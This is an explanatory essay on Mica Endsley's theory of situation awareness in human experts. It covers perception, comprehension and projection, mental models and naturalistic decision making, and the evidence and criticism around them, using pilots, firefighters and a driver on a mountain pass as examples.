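# Mica Endsley on expertise, mental models and naturalistic decision making

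## What is situation awareness, and what part does it play in expert decisions?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers began studying it seriously in the late 1980s, mostly in fighter pilots, and later applied the idea to air traffic control, driving, anaesthesia and nuclear control rooms. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed the most widely used model of SA. She argues that experts do well largely because experience has taught them to understand a situation and anticipate how it will develop.

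Endsley (2006), in *Expertise and Situation Awareness*, uses the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who set or tied 49 National Hockey League records, as an example of situation awareness (SA). She quotes a magazine profile whose writer rated Gretzky's shot as average at best but saw a gift in how he read the game. Where most spectators, and sometimes the other players, saw only a scramble, Gretzky saw a pattern and knew early where the play was going. He would circle far from the action, apparently to no purpose, then dash to a spot just before the puck got there. Endsley concludes that SA is a cornerstone of expertise in most fields, even ones that look purely physical, and that it often develops unnoticed alongside more visible skills. One journalist's portrait of one player can't establish that, but it shows what she thinks people miss when they explain expertise only by technique and good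 choices.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

In 1988, Endsley formally defined situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. She calls these Levels 1, 2 and 3.

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, give the example of a fighter pilot. Perception is noticing several aircraft, identifying them as enemy fighters and registering their spacing. Comprehension is matching that spacing to a known formation, so the pilot understands the separate aircraft as a group. Projection is foreseeing their next move, based on how such a formation tends to attack an aircraft at this position and heading. The pilot chooses an evasive manoeuvre only after this, and a well-trained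 pilot may simply recall one.

A novice might see the same aircraft as an expert but not understand the situation. Endsley and Jones acknowledge that beginners can sometimes perceive as well as experienced people, but are far worse at combining what they perceive. The difference comes from mental models (lasting knowledge of how a kind of system works) and schemas (stored patterns of typical situations).

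Which elements matter depends on what the person is trying to do. A crew gets little from its longitude and latitude; it needs to know where it is relative to its base or target. Similarly, a display that shows how far the remaining fuel will carry the aircraft spares the pilot from working that out from fuel, speed and altitude. But situation awareness, as Endsley uses the term, exists only in a person's head, so the data in a cockpit doesn't count as situation awareness until someone makes sense of it.

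### What naturalistic decision making was reacting against

This way of thinking fitted naturalistic decision making (NDM), a movement that was forming at the same time. NDM is the study of how people use experience to decide in real settings, and its founders were unhappy with the state of decision research. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) trace the older work to mathematical models from economics and game theory, and to statistical models used to expose biases in judgement. Most of the testing took place in laboratories. Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly write in the opening chapter that the field had focused mostly on the "decision event", the moment when one person surveys a fixed set of options, weighs the consequences and picks the best.

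One of their counterexamples is a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke at the front, walks round the side and finds a laundry chute alight in the basement. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. They report that it has climbed past them, and from the front he now sees smoke pouring from the eaves. He realizes that the fire has gone up the chute and along the top floor, so he calls for a second unit and switches his crew from fighting the fire to searching for residents. Everyone gets out, but the fire guts the building.

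Orasanu and Connolly grant that this can be rewritten as a choice among hoses, searches and reinforcements, with each option scored against the commander's values, but they think the rewriting loses something. The commander's understanding of the fire had changed between his first order and his second.

The US Army Research Institute started a programme of more practical decision research in 1985, and in September 1989 it sponsored a workshop in Dayton, Ohio, for over 30 people working on such problems. The term NDM first appeared that year, according to Caroline Zsambok's introduction to Zsambok and Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1997), a volume that grew out of a second conference in 1994. She lists eight conditions that the first meeting identified as typical of real decisions:

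- ill-structured problems
- uncertain, changing environments
- shifting, vague or competing goals
- loops of action and feedback, in place of one-shot choices
- time stress
- high stakes
- several people taking part
- an organisation with goals and norms of its own

Zsambok adds that NDM researchers study experienced people, whereas older experiments had mostly used inexperienced ones. They want to know how experienced people actually decide, rather than how they should decide by a rational standard. They study SA as well as the choice of an option, so SA was part of how the field defined itself. Laboratory work can qualify as NDM research if it keeps enough of the real conditions. Ross, Shafer and Klein, in *Professional Judgments and "Naturalistic Decision Making"* (2006), later described the field's subject as expert practitioners "trying to figure out what to do under difficult circumstances".

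The dispute mattered in practice because the military required commanders to develop and compare several courses of action even when time was short and one workable option was obvious. Zsambok reports that researchers had also seen training based on formal models produce counterproductive behaviour. Endsley and Jones still see a place for the classical method in important, well-defined problems when there is plenty of time to evaluate options. Long-range planning may qualify, but little else in a military operation does.

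### Klein's recognition model

Gary Klein, whose firm organised the Dayton workshop, offered the best-known alternative. He had studied fire commanders and rarely saw them compare options. In his recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical, along with a typical course of action for it. The person may then imagine carrying out that action to see whether it would work here, which Klein calls mental simulation. This can be fast because the person evaluates one option at a time.

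By 1997 Klein had added a diagnostic step to his model for unclear situations. Before choosing an action, the decision maker checks an uncertain assessment or compares rival explanations of what has happened. Zsambok also summarises a study of skilled chess players that supports the model. The first move they considered was a good one, time pressure did not severely impair their play, and they could adopt a move without comparing it with others.

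### Where Endsley draws the line

Endsley accepts much of this. She and Jones describe expert decision making in dynamic settings as pattern matching. Experts match the situation to a class held in memory, often with a response already stored, and act almost at once. According to Zsambok's summary, Endsley's chapter in the 1997 volume offers a general model of how people come to understand a situation. The model covers the three levels of SA and how people select goals, attend to critical cues, form expectations and act. Zsambok considers it similar to other models of human performance, except for its emphasis on SA.

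In the simplest form of Klein's model, recognising the situation is a single step, whereas Endsley's model divides it into parts that can fail separately. A pilot may miss another aircraft, for example, or see it and misjudge what it is doing. Her model also covers people who can't match the situation to anything they know, such as novices or experts facing a new kind of trouble, and who have to work out what is happening piece by piece. Even someone who compares options carefully needs to understand the situation first.

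The picture a person forms also affects how they decide. Endsley and Jones cite a study by Adelman and colleagues of officers who controlled Patriot air defence missiles. The order in which the officers received information made as much as a fivefold difference to their decisions to engage.

Endsley treats SA and decision making as separate, even though recognizing a situation often includes knowing what to do about it. One could therefore argue that the two are a single act and that the distinction is the theorist's invention. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (Endsley, 2000), a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London, shows SA, decision making and performance as separate stages, with SA driving the decision process. Endsley and Jones do much the same with the OODA loop, Colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They replace observing and orienting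 with SA and leave deciding and acting unchanged.

Endsley separates situation awareness (SA), decision making and performance because a person can succeed at one and fail at the next. A pilot can understand a situation but not know the right response, or know it but lack the time to carry it out. Endsley and Jones report that, in a 1990 study of air-to-air combat, she found a significant link between SA and performance only among pilots with the technical and operational ability to use what they knew. A year earlier, Venturino, Hamilton and Dvorchak found that SA and the choice of firing point together predicted how combat pilots performed.

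Endsley's 1990 study indicated that pilots with poor situation awareness (SA) could still avoid a poor result if they realised they no longer understood the situation and changed how they flew. A crew that misunderstands its situation can also be lucky. For these reasons, Endsley treats good SA as raising the odds of good performance without guaranteeing it.

Confidence also weakens the link between situation awareness and decisions. Someone who doubts an accurate picture of the situation will probably hold back and look for more information, while someone who is sure of a false one will act boldly and may persuade others to follow. Endsley and Jones consider this second combination the most dangerous. The view that fully merges situation awareness with decision making has trouble explaining why someone who has read the situation correctly doesn't act. Klein's model explains this better because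 it allows for mental simulation and diagnosis between recognising a situation and acting on it. His disagreement with Endsley is therefore smaller than the contrast between "recognition" and "stages" suggests.

In a 1996 study of naval tactical commanders, Kaempf and colleagues found that officers matched events to situations they already knew in 87% of cases and built a story to explain the events in 12%. They mentally simulated an action in 18%. Endsley and Jones, using a 1993 report by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, present the results a little differently. They report that 95% of 183 decisions relied on recognition, and that 87% of those involved matching and 13% story building. Their version blurs the distinction between how officers worked out what they were facing, which the matching and story-building figures describe, and how they chose what to do about it.

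Both sides can cite the study as support. The officers relied mostly on matching and seldom rehearsed actions, as one would expect if recognising a situation usually settles the response. But an officer who has to invent an explanation for puzzling events is trying to understand the situation before any response is attached to it, and an officer who simulates an action has recognised something but not yet decided what to do. Endsley's separation of situation awareness from decision making is visible in that minority of cases. In the rest, it may only be a convenient way to sort out afterwards what went right or wrong. Counts of strategies can't take the argument much further, because they don't show whether the officers understood the situation correctly.

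### Counting accidents

Accident records look like a better place to find out, because an investigator can ask whether a crew misread its situation or mishandled one it understood. Writers on SA most often quote a figure of 88%, but they disagree about what it measures. According to Zsambok, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that human error in situation assessment caused 88% of aircraft accidents in a four-year period.

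In slides from 2000, Endsley makes a narrower claim, that SA was a major causal factor in 88% of accidents *associated with human error*. She cites her own 1994 review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992.

Her version is the one to trust. The NTSB study published that year, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), covers 1978 through 1990, which is the wrong period and the wrong length. The confusion probably arose because Endsley worked from the board's accident reports. She and Jones mention a review of such reports when they give another of her results, that attention problems in taking in data accounted for 31% of airline accidents involving pilot error. The 88% comes from one researcher's classification of accidents involving human error, so it does not mean that poor SA causes nearly nine in ten of all crashes.

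Analysts who classify accidents differently have put more emphasis on decision errors. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1994 analysis of 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. The board concluded that tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. This doesn't contradict Endsley, since a crew can decide badly because it has misread the situation, and the accident can then appear under both headings.

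Endsley also found that 26.6% of accidents involved poor decisions even though the crew's SA appeared adequate. This is the most direct support for her separation of the stages, because there should be few such cases if recognition and decision were a single act. It also limits how much improving SA alone could help. If the 26.6% and the 88% are shares of the same set of accidents, they must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. This is plausible because a crew may misread the situation at one point in a flight and make a poor decision at another point when it understands what is happening.

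After an accident, investigators reconstruct what a crew knew, often from what the crew did. In the commentary that opens the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings of Ohio State University argued that SA is an abstraction and that nobody should use it to explain a human error. He considered the explanation circular because the error is the evidence for the poor SA that supposedly caused it. Investigators have still found the idea useful. Strauch (2016), himself at the NTSB, compares a marine accident with an earlier aviation accident and argues that NDM research and SA theory, which developed between the two, helped investigators examine the decisions of the people in charge. But to show that poor SA caused a bad decision, someone has to measure what the person knew separately from how things turned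 out.

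## How do mental models let experts understand a situation and foresee what comes next?

People can attend to only a few things at once, and they can hold only a little in working memory, the short-term store where they process what they have just perceived. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley identified both as critical limits on situation awareness, or knowing what is going on, and presented mental models and goal-directed behaviour as the ways around them.

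A novice has to do almost everything in working memory. As Endsley and Jones describe it, the novice uses it to combine new information with what he already knows, form a picture, project it forward and decide what to do. Looking, choosing and acting also compete for attention, so watching one thing closely can mean losing track of another. Endsley and Jones give the example of flying a single-seat aircraft low at night, which easily overloads a pilot. Experts face the same limits when a situation is new to them, because experience gives them ways to use less working memory but doesn't enlarge it. Novices' reliance on working memory would explain why Sohn and Doane (2004), in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, found that spatial working memory capacity was the best predictor of SA among novice pilots.

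### From a goal to an action

Endsley uses a car engine to show how the pieces of knowledge differ. Suppose an experienced driver is taking a loaded car over a mountain pass and wants to reach the top without damaging the engine. That goal determines which mental model the driver uses, in this case her lasting knowledge of how an engine produces heat, how the coolant carries it away and how a long climb affects both. If her goal were to find the right turning, she would use her knowledge of roads.

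The mental model then guides her attention. She knows that the temperature gauge matters but moves slowly, so a glance every minute or two is enough. According to Endsley and Jones, people keep in long-term memory the priority of each kind of information and how often that information changes, and use this knowledge to decide where to look.

Next she matches what she sees to one of her schemas, in this case an engine running hot on a climb. The match only has to be the best available fit, so she can recognise the condition even on an unfamiliar road in an unfamiliar car. The match gives her comprehension, because she now understands the high needle and the steep road as a single condition with a known cause.

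She uses the mental model again for projection. Because the model includes how the system changes over time, she can run it forward from the present state to foresee what the engine will do. Endsley and Jones consider projection one of the most taxing parts of SA and suspect that it takes a fairly well-developed mental model.

She may also have a script, a stored sequence of actions attached to the schema: slow down, switch off the air conditioning, and turn up the heater to draw heat from the engine. If so, she can retrieve the whole response in one step, much as in Klein's RPD model. If not, she can still work out a response from her forecast.

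Her situation model, Endsley's other name for SA, is what she believes about this engine at this moment, including the temperature, the reason for it and what will happen if she carries on. She has her mental model even when the car is in the garage, and it may stay the same for years, while her situation model changes from one minute to the next. A broken gauge can make the situation model false even if she understands engines correctly. A schema is more like a situation model than a mental model is, since it also describes an engine in a particular condition, but it describes a type of situation rather than the current one.

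### The same gauge, read by a novice and an expert

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the coolant normally runs at 90°C and the engine overheats at 120°C. The gauge shows 104°C and has been rising by 2°C a minute. The top of the pass is three minutes away.

| Level of SA | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sees 104°C, but didn't look earlier and so misses the rise | Sees 104°C, remembers 100°C two minutes ago and notes the gradient |
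| Comprehension | Knows the figure is higher than usual, but not whether it matters | Concludes that the climb is heating the engine and that the cooling system still works |
| Projection | Has no idea how long the engine will last | Expects about 110°C at the top, then a fall on the way down |

The expert makes the forecast by adding three minutes' rise, at 2°C a minute, to the present 104°C. If the climb went on, the engine would overheat in (120 − 104) / 2 = 8 minutes. A novice could do this sum if he knew the limit, had noted the earlier reading and had attention to spare on a mountain road. But he doesn't know that these are the numbers to use, and he can't judge whether the temperature will keep rising at the same rate.

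Suppose the expert also notices the sweet smell of leaking coolant. The gauge still shows 104°C, but she now expects the engine to heat up faster as the coolant drains away. If the temperature rises by 2°C in the next minute, then by 3°C, 4°C and 5°C in the following three, it will reach 118°C after four minutes. At 6°C a minute, it will reach 120°C about twenty seconds later. She has a little over four minutes instead of eight, and she can no longer count on the descent to cool the engine.

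So projection depends on comprehension. A display that counted down the minutes to overheating would help the novice, and Endsley and Jones expect such automatic forecasts to help inexperienced operators most. But if there were a leak, a countdown based only on the present rate would show nearly twice the time actually left, and the novice would have no reason to doubt it.

### When a cue changes the goal

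So far the driver has worked from her goal down to the gauge. Endsley and Jones call this goal-driven processing, and they call the reverse, in which what she perceives changes her goal, data-driven processing. Suppose the same driver is looking for her hotel when a red warning lamp comes on. She had no reason to check the engine while looking for a hotel, but the lamp catches her eye and she recognises what it means. Protecting the engine becomes her goal, and she switches to a different mental model, which changes what she looks for.

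Endsley and Jones argue that people in changing environments have to keep alternating between data-driven and goal-driven processing. Someone who is purely data-driven responds to every new signal, gets overloaded and achieves little, while someone who is purely goal-driven works efficiently but misses signs that something else now matters more.

They therefore advise designers to save flashing lights and strong colours for cues that ought to change the operator's goal, because such signals pull attention away from whatever a person is doing. A system shouldn't hide information just because it is irrelevant to the current goal, and it should always give operators an overview across all their goals. Endsley and Jones also want designers to reduce the amount of data by removing only what isn't relevant to any of the operator's SA needs. This assumes that designers can list those needs in advance,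 but the list is least likely to be complete for unusual events, when an operator most needs to notice something unexpected.

Expectations also affect what people see. A crew learns from a briefing or simulator rehearsal what to look for and how to interpret it. Crew members then take in information faster when it matches their expectations and are more likely to misread it when it doesn't.

### How experience builds the knowledge

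To explain how people acquire mental models, Endsley draws on *Induction*, a 1986 book by John Holland, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Paul Thagard that she still cites in the 2018 revision of her chapter on expertise. In their theory, a mental model sorts states of the world into categories and predicts how one category gives way to another.

The test of such a model can be written as an equation. Let *x* be the present state of the engine, *C* the driver's way of sorting states into categories, *F* what the engine really does over the next few minutes and *f* what she predicts it will do. Her model is sound when

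f(C(x)) = C(F(x))

On the left, she sorts the engine into a category now and predicts its next category. On the right, she waits and then sorts the engine by its condition at that point. If she first sorts it as "hot from climbing" and predicts "normal after the summit", the two sides agree when the temperature drops on the way down.

When they disagree, she has something to learn. Perhaps the engine was still heating up halfway down the other side, and she found a puddle of coolant under the car. She can keep the rule about climbs, which works nearly every time, and add a narrower category, "hot, with a smell of coolant", with its own prediction that overrides the general rule when it applies. After years of such corrections, she has a few broad rules with many narrower exceptions, and she is better at picking the cues that tell one category from another.

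This kind of learning needs feedback. A driver who always hands the car back before she sees whether the engine cools or fails could drive many miles without improving her predictions.

Endsley and Jones cite the air war over Vietnam as evidence that experience matters. Most of the pilots who were lost went down during their first ten missions, and Endsley and Jones argue that these crews hadn't yet built the mental models and schemas they needed to assess combat quickly. The US Air Force responded with exercises such as Red Flag and Green Flag, which let crews gain similar experience before combat. The losses fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. New pilots were also less practised at handling their aircraft under fire, and the weakest may have been shot down early, which would exaggerate how much the survivors had learned.

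Closer evidence comes from a study of battle command by Serfaty and colleagues, which Zsambok summarises in *Naturalistic Decision Making*. The study tested whether experts have more complex mental models than novices. The more expert participants produced more detailed plans with more contingencies, went straight to the critical unknowns, asked diagnostic questions, and could "see" what might go wrong with their own plans. In all, five measures of behaviour supported the hypothesis. Someone with many exceptions stored under each general rule ought to behave like this, but other ways of organising knowledge in memory might produce the same behaviour.

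### Filling the gaps

Categories also supply default values, the characteristics a person expects anything in the category to have. Our driver can't see how much coolant is in the engine, so she assumes the normal amount, as almost any car in good repair would have. Her forecast of 110°C at the top depends on that assumption. Endsley and Jones say that expert pilots fill in missing facts about enemy aircraft in the same way, while novices have far more trouble when data are missing. Defaults also save effort when there is too much information, because the expert can leave some of it unchecked.

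A default is still a guess, and people are safer if they remember that. Endsley and Jones believe that people keep track of how sure they are, and that small shifts in confidence can dramatically change their conclusions. The driver might notice a faint smell that could be coolant or could come from the lorry ahead. The smell proves nothing about her engine, but it could still make her pull over, because so much of her forecast depends on the engine having coolant.

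Sometimes no schema fits well, or two fit equally badly. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson's Recognition/Metacognition model, which Zsambok also describes, covers these cases by adding a set of skills for checking recognition. The decision maker identifies the key assessments, tests whether the story built on them is complete and consistent, and constructs another story if too much of the evidence conflicts. The researchers trained Army and Navy command staff in these skills and compared them with staff who had no such training. The trained group considered more factors, and paid more attention to conflicting information and less to irrelevant information. Experts who didn't know which group was which judged that the trained participants understood the situation better. This suggests that people can get better at noticing a bad match without learning more patterns. Endsley's mechanism allows for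 such checking but is less specific about how people do it.

### Working memory as active long-term memory

This raises the question of where experts hold their picture of the situation. If SA had to fit into a small, separate working memory, a good mental model would be of limited use, because experts would face the same capacity limit as novices.

Endsley treats working memory as an activated part of long-term memory. The idea comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, whose 1988 article Endsley cites in 2018. On this view, a familiar cue activates knowledge where it is already stored, rather than causing it to be copied into a separate store, and the person attends to a small part of what is active. When the driver sees the gauge at 104°C, much of what she knows about hot engines becomes available without her holding it all in mind. The novice sees the same number but activates very little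 knowledge, so he has to make an effort to keep the pieces together in his mind.

Endsley also cites K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, who proposed in 1995 that experts acquire a "long-term working memory". With practice in a field, people learn to store new information in long-term memory as it arrives, in a form they can retrieve quickly. Cowan's idea is about how everyone's memory works, whereas long-term working memory is a skill that experts have and novices lack, and it should be of little help outside the expert's field. Endsley can use Cowan's idea to explain how a cue can make so much knowledge available, and Ericsson and Kintsch's to explain how an expert can keep track of more new facts than working memory should hold.

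### What automaticity saves and what it costs

With enough practice, people can also do things without much attention, which psychologists call automaticity. Endsley and Jones, citing a 1988 paper by Gordon Logan, describe automatic processing as fast, autonomous and effortless. A practised driver changes gear without thinking about it, which leaves her attention free for the road and the gauge.

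However, automatic processes make little use of feedback. Someone who drives the same way home every evening may go straight past a stop sign put up that morning, because the routine doesn't include checking whether the junction has changed. Endsley and Jones therefore welcome automaticity in moving the stick and rudder of an aircraft, but they think crews need to guard against it in cognitive tasks when the situation is critical. In an untypical situation, it can lower SA, leading to later and worse decisions.

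Endsley treats the ability to match a situation to a schema instantly, without deliberate reasoning, as one of the expert's main advantages. That sounds like automatic processing, which fits a little awkwardly with her view that automaticity is no substitute for SA. The two claims are compatible if the matching can be automatic as long as the person is aware of the result and can question it. A driver must know that she thinks the engine is overheating, even if she doesn't know how she recognised it. Otherwise she can't notice that the smell of coolant doesn't fit, or tell a passenger why she is stopping. Endsley doesn't accept automaticity as a substitute because a person who goes directly from cue to response has no situation model to correct when an unusual case turns up, as it eventually does in complex work.

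### Do theories of expert decisions need both kinds of model?

Raanan Lipshitz and Orit Ben Shaul reached a similar division between lasting knowledge and a current picture in a different way. For their chapter in the 1997 NDM volume, they compared expert and novice gunboat commanders of the Israel Defense Forces in a realistic simulator of sea combat. They found differences that, in their view, Klein's RPD model couldn't satisfactorily explain, because recognition alone wasn't enough to account for them. They concluded that a theory of NDM needs both schemata, which are abstract structures in memory, and mental models, which are representations of the specific situation that people build using those schemata as a guide.

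A theory of expertise needs to include both stored patterns and the current picture. Two commanders may share the same stored pattern of an enemy attack and still disagree about tonight's battle because one of them hasn't noticed a boat. Stored patterns alone can't account for that disagreement. The current picture can describe it, but can't explain why experienced commanders generally form better pictures from the same radar screen.

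The objection was aimed at Klein and does little to weaken Endsley's account, which already included both parts. The vocabulary is confusing because the two sides use "mental model" for opposite things.

| What the term refers to | Endsley | Lipshitz and Ben Shaul |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting knowledge of how a kind of system works | Mental model | Schema |
| Stored pattern of a typical situation | Schema | Schema |
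| Beliefs about the situation now | Situation model, or SA | Mental model |

Endsley's own wording sometimes made it easy to confuse a mental model, which is lasting knowledge, with a situation model, which is current belief. In their 1997 report, she and Jones describe how people match the "state" of their mental model, determined by the current situation, to known situations. She would call that state a situation model.

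Lipshitz and Ben Shaul relate their proposal to the work of the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a cycle in which expectations guide what people look for and what they find changes their expectations. They call their version "recognition-primed decision making as schemata-driven mental modeling". Zsambok valued it because it specifies how five elements of a decision influence one another, which lets researchers derive and test hypotheses. NDM researchers had worried at both their first two conferences that the field's theory was developing too slowly.

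Lipshitz and Ben Shaul still differ from Endsley in substance. They put all lasting knowledge under schemata, while she separates knowledge of how a system works from the stored patterns of its typical states. Her distinction is useful when no stored pattern fits the situation. A driver who has never met a failed water pump has no schema for it, but if she knows that the pump moves the coolant, she can work out that the engine will heat up even on a flat road. Someone who had learned only a list of typical faults couldn't do that. In everyday cases the two kinds of knowledge would lead to the same conclusion, so only unfamiliar problems are likely to show which one a person is using.

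In her 2000 paper *Situation Models: An Avenue to the Modeling of Mental Models*, Endsley used the distinction to propose a way of studying mental models. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, and experts often can't describe their own, but researchers can ask people what they believe about the present situation and what they expect to happen, then infer the lasting knowledge behind the answers. For example, a driver who correctly reports 104°C but expects the engine to cool on a steeper climb probably misunderstands something about engines.

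However, one answer is rarely enough for that inference. The driver might know what a climb does to an engine but believe the road is about to level out. To tell a faulty mental model from a mistaken belief about the road, the researcher would have to question her at each level of SA and check whether she made the same error in different situations.

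## How strong is the evidence, and where does expertise mislead?

Endsley tests situation awareness (SA) with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which records what a person knows before anyone can see the outcome. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions about that moment. If the driver on the mountain pass were in a simulator, the researcher might ask her for the coolant temperature, whether the cooling system was working, and what the temperature would be at the top. These questions test perception, comprehension and projection, in that order. The researcher then compares her answers with those of experts who know the whole situation.

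In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) draw on 14 systematic reviews of at least 477 studies and urge researchers to follow the published procedure closely. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a run, and later ones should follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each should last at most two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. They also advise against combining the answers into a single score, because a total would hide the difference between a driver who misread a gauge and one who read it correctly but saw no danger in it.

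The answers would be worthless if people forgot the situation as soon as the screen went blank, but Endsley found that pilots could still report it five to six minutes after a freeze. Information held only in working memory usually fades within seconds unless people keep repeating it, so this finding fits her view that experts rely largely on long-term memory. Moens and colleagues report that a later review of hers found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. However, the pilots may have inferred some answers from their knowledge of typical engagements, in which case their scores partly reflect good guessing.

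### Comparing experts and novices

In Endsley's 1990 air-combat simulations, pilots who could recall where the other aircraft were had more successful missions. In *Theories of Expertise as Models for Understanding Situation Awareness*, Crane (1992) saw a close resemblance between this finding and William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 work on chess. Chase and Simon showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. The best players remembered far more than weaker ones, but lost their advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. They recognised familiar arrangements and remembered a few groups instead of many separate pieces, rather than having better memories in general.

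The chess result is so convincing because the experiment also tested scrambled boards. A comparable test for pilots would freeze some scenarios with aircraft in formations that no air force uses. If experts lost their advantage in those scenarios, stored patterns would probably explain the advantage. A link between recall and mission success is weaker evidence, because a pilot who flies well may also have more attention to spare for remembering aircraft.

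Crane concluded that situation awareness (SA) is a product of expertise and not a separate skill, and that training aimed directly at SA would be "fruitless". Crane recommended instead that pilots gain broader and deeper tactical experience, with more experienced pilots helping them interpret what happened. Endsley evidently thought direct training was worth trying, since she and colleagues at her company, SA Technologies, later evaluated computer-based SA training for general aviation pilots.

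Endsley and Cheryl Bolstad (1994) found that fighter pilots with better SA also tended to be better at pattern matching. Endsley's theory would predict this, but it doesn't show that experience was responsible. Some pilots may be quicker at matching patterns of any kind, and they might have had better SA from their first flight.

Federico (1995) came closer to testing what experience adds. He compared 28 senior naval officers with 52 junior ones and found that the senior officers made more use of context when they judged tactical situations, but he found no difference in the number of schemas the two groups had. This fits poorly with the idea that experts do better because they have stored more patterns, an explanation Crane also reports from research on chess and bridge. It fits Endsley's account better if experience mainly improves the cues people use to tell patterns apart. The junior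 officers also weren't complete beginners, so they may already have learned the main categories.

Morrow, Miller and colleagues compared understanding and decisions in the same group of airline and private pilots. *The Influence of Pilot Expertise on Comprehension and Decision-Making*, presented in 2003, gives preliminary results from 37 experts, who averaged about 9,700 flight hours, and 28 novices, who averaged about 490. The groups did not differ in education, working memory or processing speed. Each pilot read six short scenarios about large commercial aircraft. In one, a wing hit a crane on take-off, either with no apparent damage or with a loss of hydraulic pressure and a fault in the devices on the wing's leading edge.

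The experts answered more questions about the scenarios correctly and chose better responses, and their lead did not change when the problem was more complex. Since their working memory was no better, their advantage probably came from knowledge. They scored higher on a test of concepts relevant to the scenarios, though not reliably higher on a general aviation test.

Expertise accounted for 28.5% of the variation in decision scores, and still for 23% after Morrow and colleagues controlled for comprehension, a drop that was not statistically significant. If experts decide better because they understand better, as Endsley's theory suggests, the drop should have been much larger. But the comprehension questions were mostly about facts stated in the text, and the experts got nearly all of them right. A pilot can remember that the wing lost hydraulic pressure without realising what this will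 do to the landing, so the test probably missed the kind of understanding that matters most in Endsley's theory. The scoring may also have favoured the experts, because three airline pilots with similar training decided which responses were correct.

Researchers have also measured SA in the infantry. Strater and colleagues (2001) measured the SA of platoon leaders in virtual decision-making exercises for the US Army Research Institute. Moens and colleagues describe a study of 14 infantry participants in which SAGAT scores rose with observers' ratings. Agreement between two different methods is encouraging, but 14 people are too few to tell how close it is.

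People with more experience in a field generally have better knowledge of situations in that field. Comparisons of more and less experienced people provide much weaker evidence about whether this knowledge takes the form Endsley describes, or how much of the experts' better performance it explains.

### When a mental model misleads

Experts can face situations that match no pattern they know. Crane describes a 1986 study by Klein and colleagues of 26 fire captains with an average of 23 years' experience. The captains weighed alternatives in only 19% of 156 decisions, and half of those cases came from a single fire at an oil and gas storage complex. The local firefighters had never dealt with a fire of that size, but they had reason to know that their experience didn't cover it. It is more dangerous when a familiar pattern seems to fit and doesn't.

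Debra Jones and Endsley (1996) tried to find out how often this happens by classifying the situation awareness errors in aviation incident reports. Failures of perception made up 76% of pilots' errors and failures of comprehension about 20%. Missing, wrong or over-trusted mental models accounted for about 18% of all errors, and so for most comprehension failures.

Lacking a mental model is mainly a beginner's problem, while only someone who already has a model can trust it too much. The 18% therefore includes errors that come from too little experience and some that come with experience. It may also leave out cases where a bad model caused a failure of perception. For example, a driver who thinks engines overheat only on hills won't check the gauge on a flat road, and an analyst would probably record that she missed the reading.

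These shares are not error rates. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many chances pilots had to make each kind of error, including on uneventful flights that produced no report. Pilots check instruments constantly but may need to reinterpret the situation only occasionally, so perception could produce most of the errors even if each act of perception were very reliable.

The shares also can't show whether experts and novices fail differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 flights novices make 80 perception errors and 20 comprehension errors, while experts make 20 of each. Comprehension errors would be 20% of the novices' total and 50% of the experts', only because the experts made fewer perception errors. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that experience makes people worse at understanding situations.

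In an experiment, Jones (1997) gave air traffic controllers a false picture of the situation, followed by cues that contradicted it. They detected the error from only 35% of these cues. If each cue gave a controller an independent 35% chance of detecting the error, 27% of controllers would still be misled after three cues (0.65³ = 0.27). The real figure could be higher, because a controller who has explained away one odd signal may find it easier to explain away the next.

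The controllers did better, at 56%, when the cue was the absence of something they expected. This is a point in favour of mental models, because people often overlook what isn't there. Only a controller who expects an aircraft to call in by a certain time can notice that it hasn't. The same knowledge that lets people interpret a contradictory signal as normal can also help them notice that something is missing. But Jones's figures come from controllers who already had expectations, so they don't show that novices would have recovered faster.

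People can also acquire misleading expectations quickly, from a briefing. Taylor, Endsley and Henderson (1996) found that teams briefed in detail on what to expect fell easily into traps when events took another course. Teams without those expectations developed better habits of solving problems together. Endsley cites this work as a workshop report, so it deserves less weight than a full experiment. It does suggest that briefing crews on how the plan might fail, as well as how it should go, could help.

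### Is "poor situation awareness" an explanation?

Crane noticed in 1992 that people used situation awareness (SA) mostly to explain failures. If a pilot didn't react to an enemy aircraft or the ground, and nobody could see why, they said he had lost SA. John Flach (1995) warned, as Charles Billings did, that this explanation is circular if the crash is the only evidence that the pilot had lost SA.

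Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) extended the criticism, arguing that concepts such as SA replace one broad label with another without breaking the problem into parts that researchers can examine. A theory built on such a label is also hard to falsify. If a pilot with good SA crashes or one with poor SA lands safely, a defender of the theory can attribute the outcome to luck or some other factor. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had similarly described SA in 1995 as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities".

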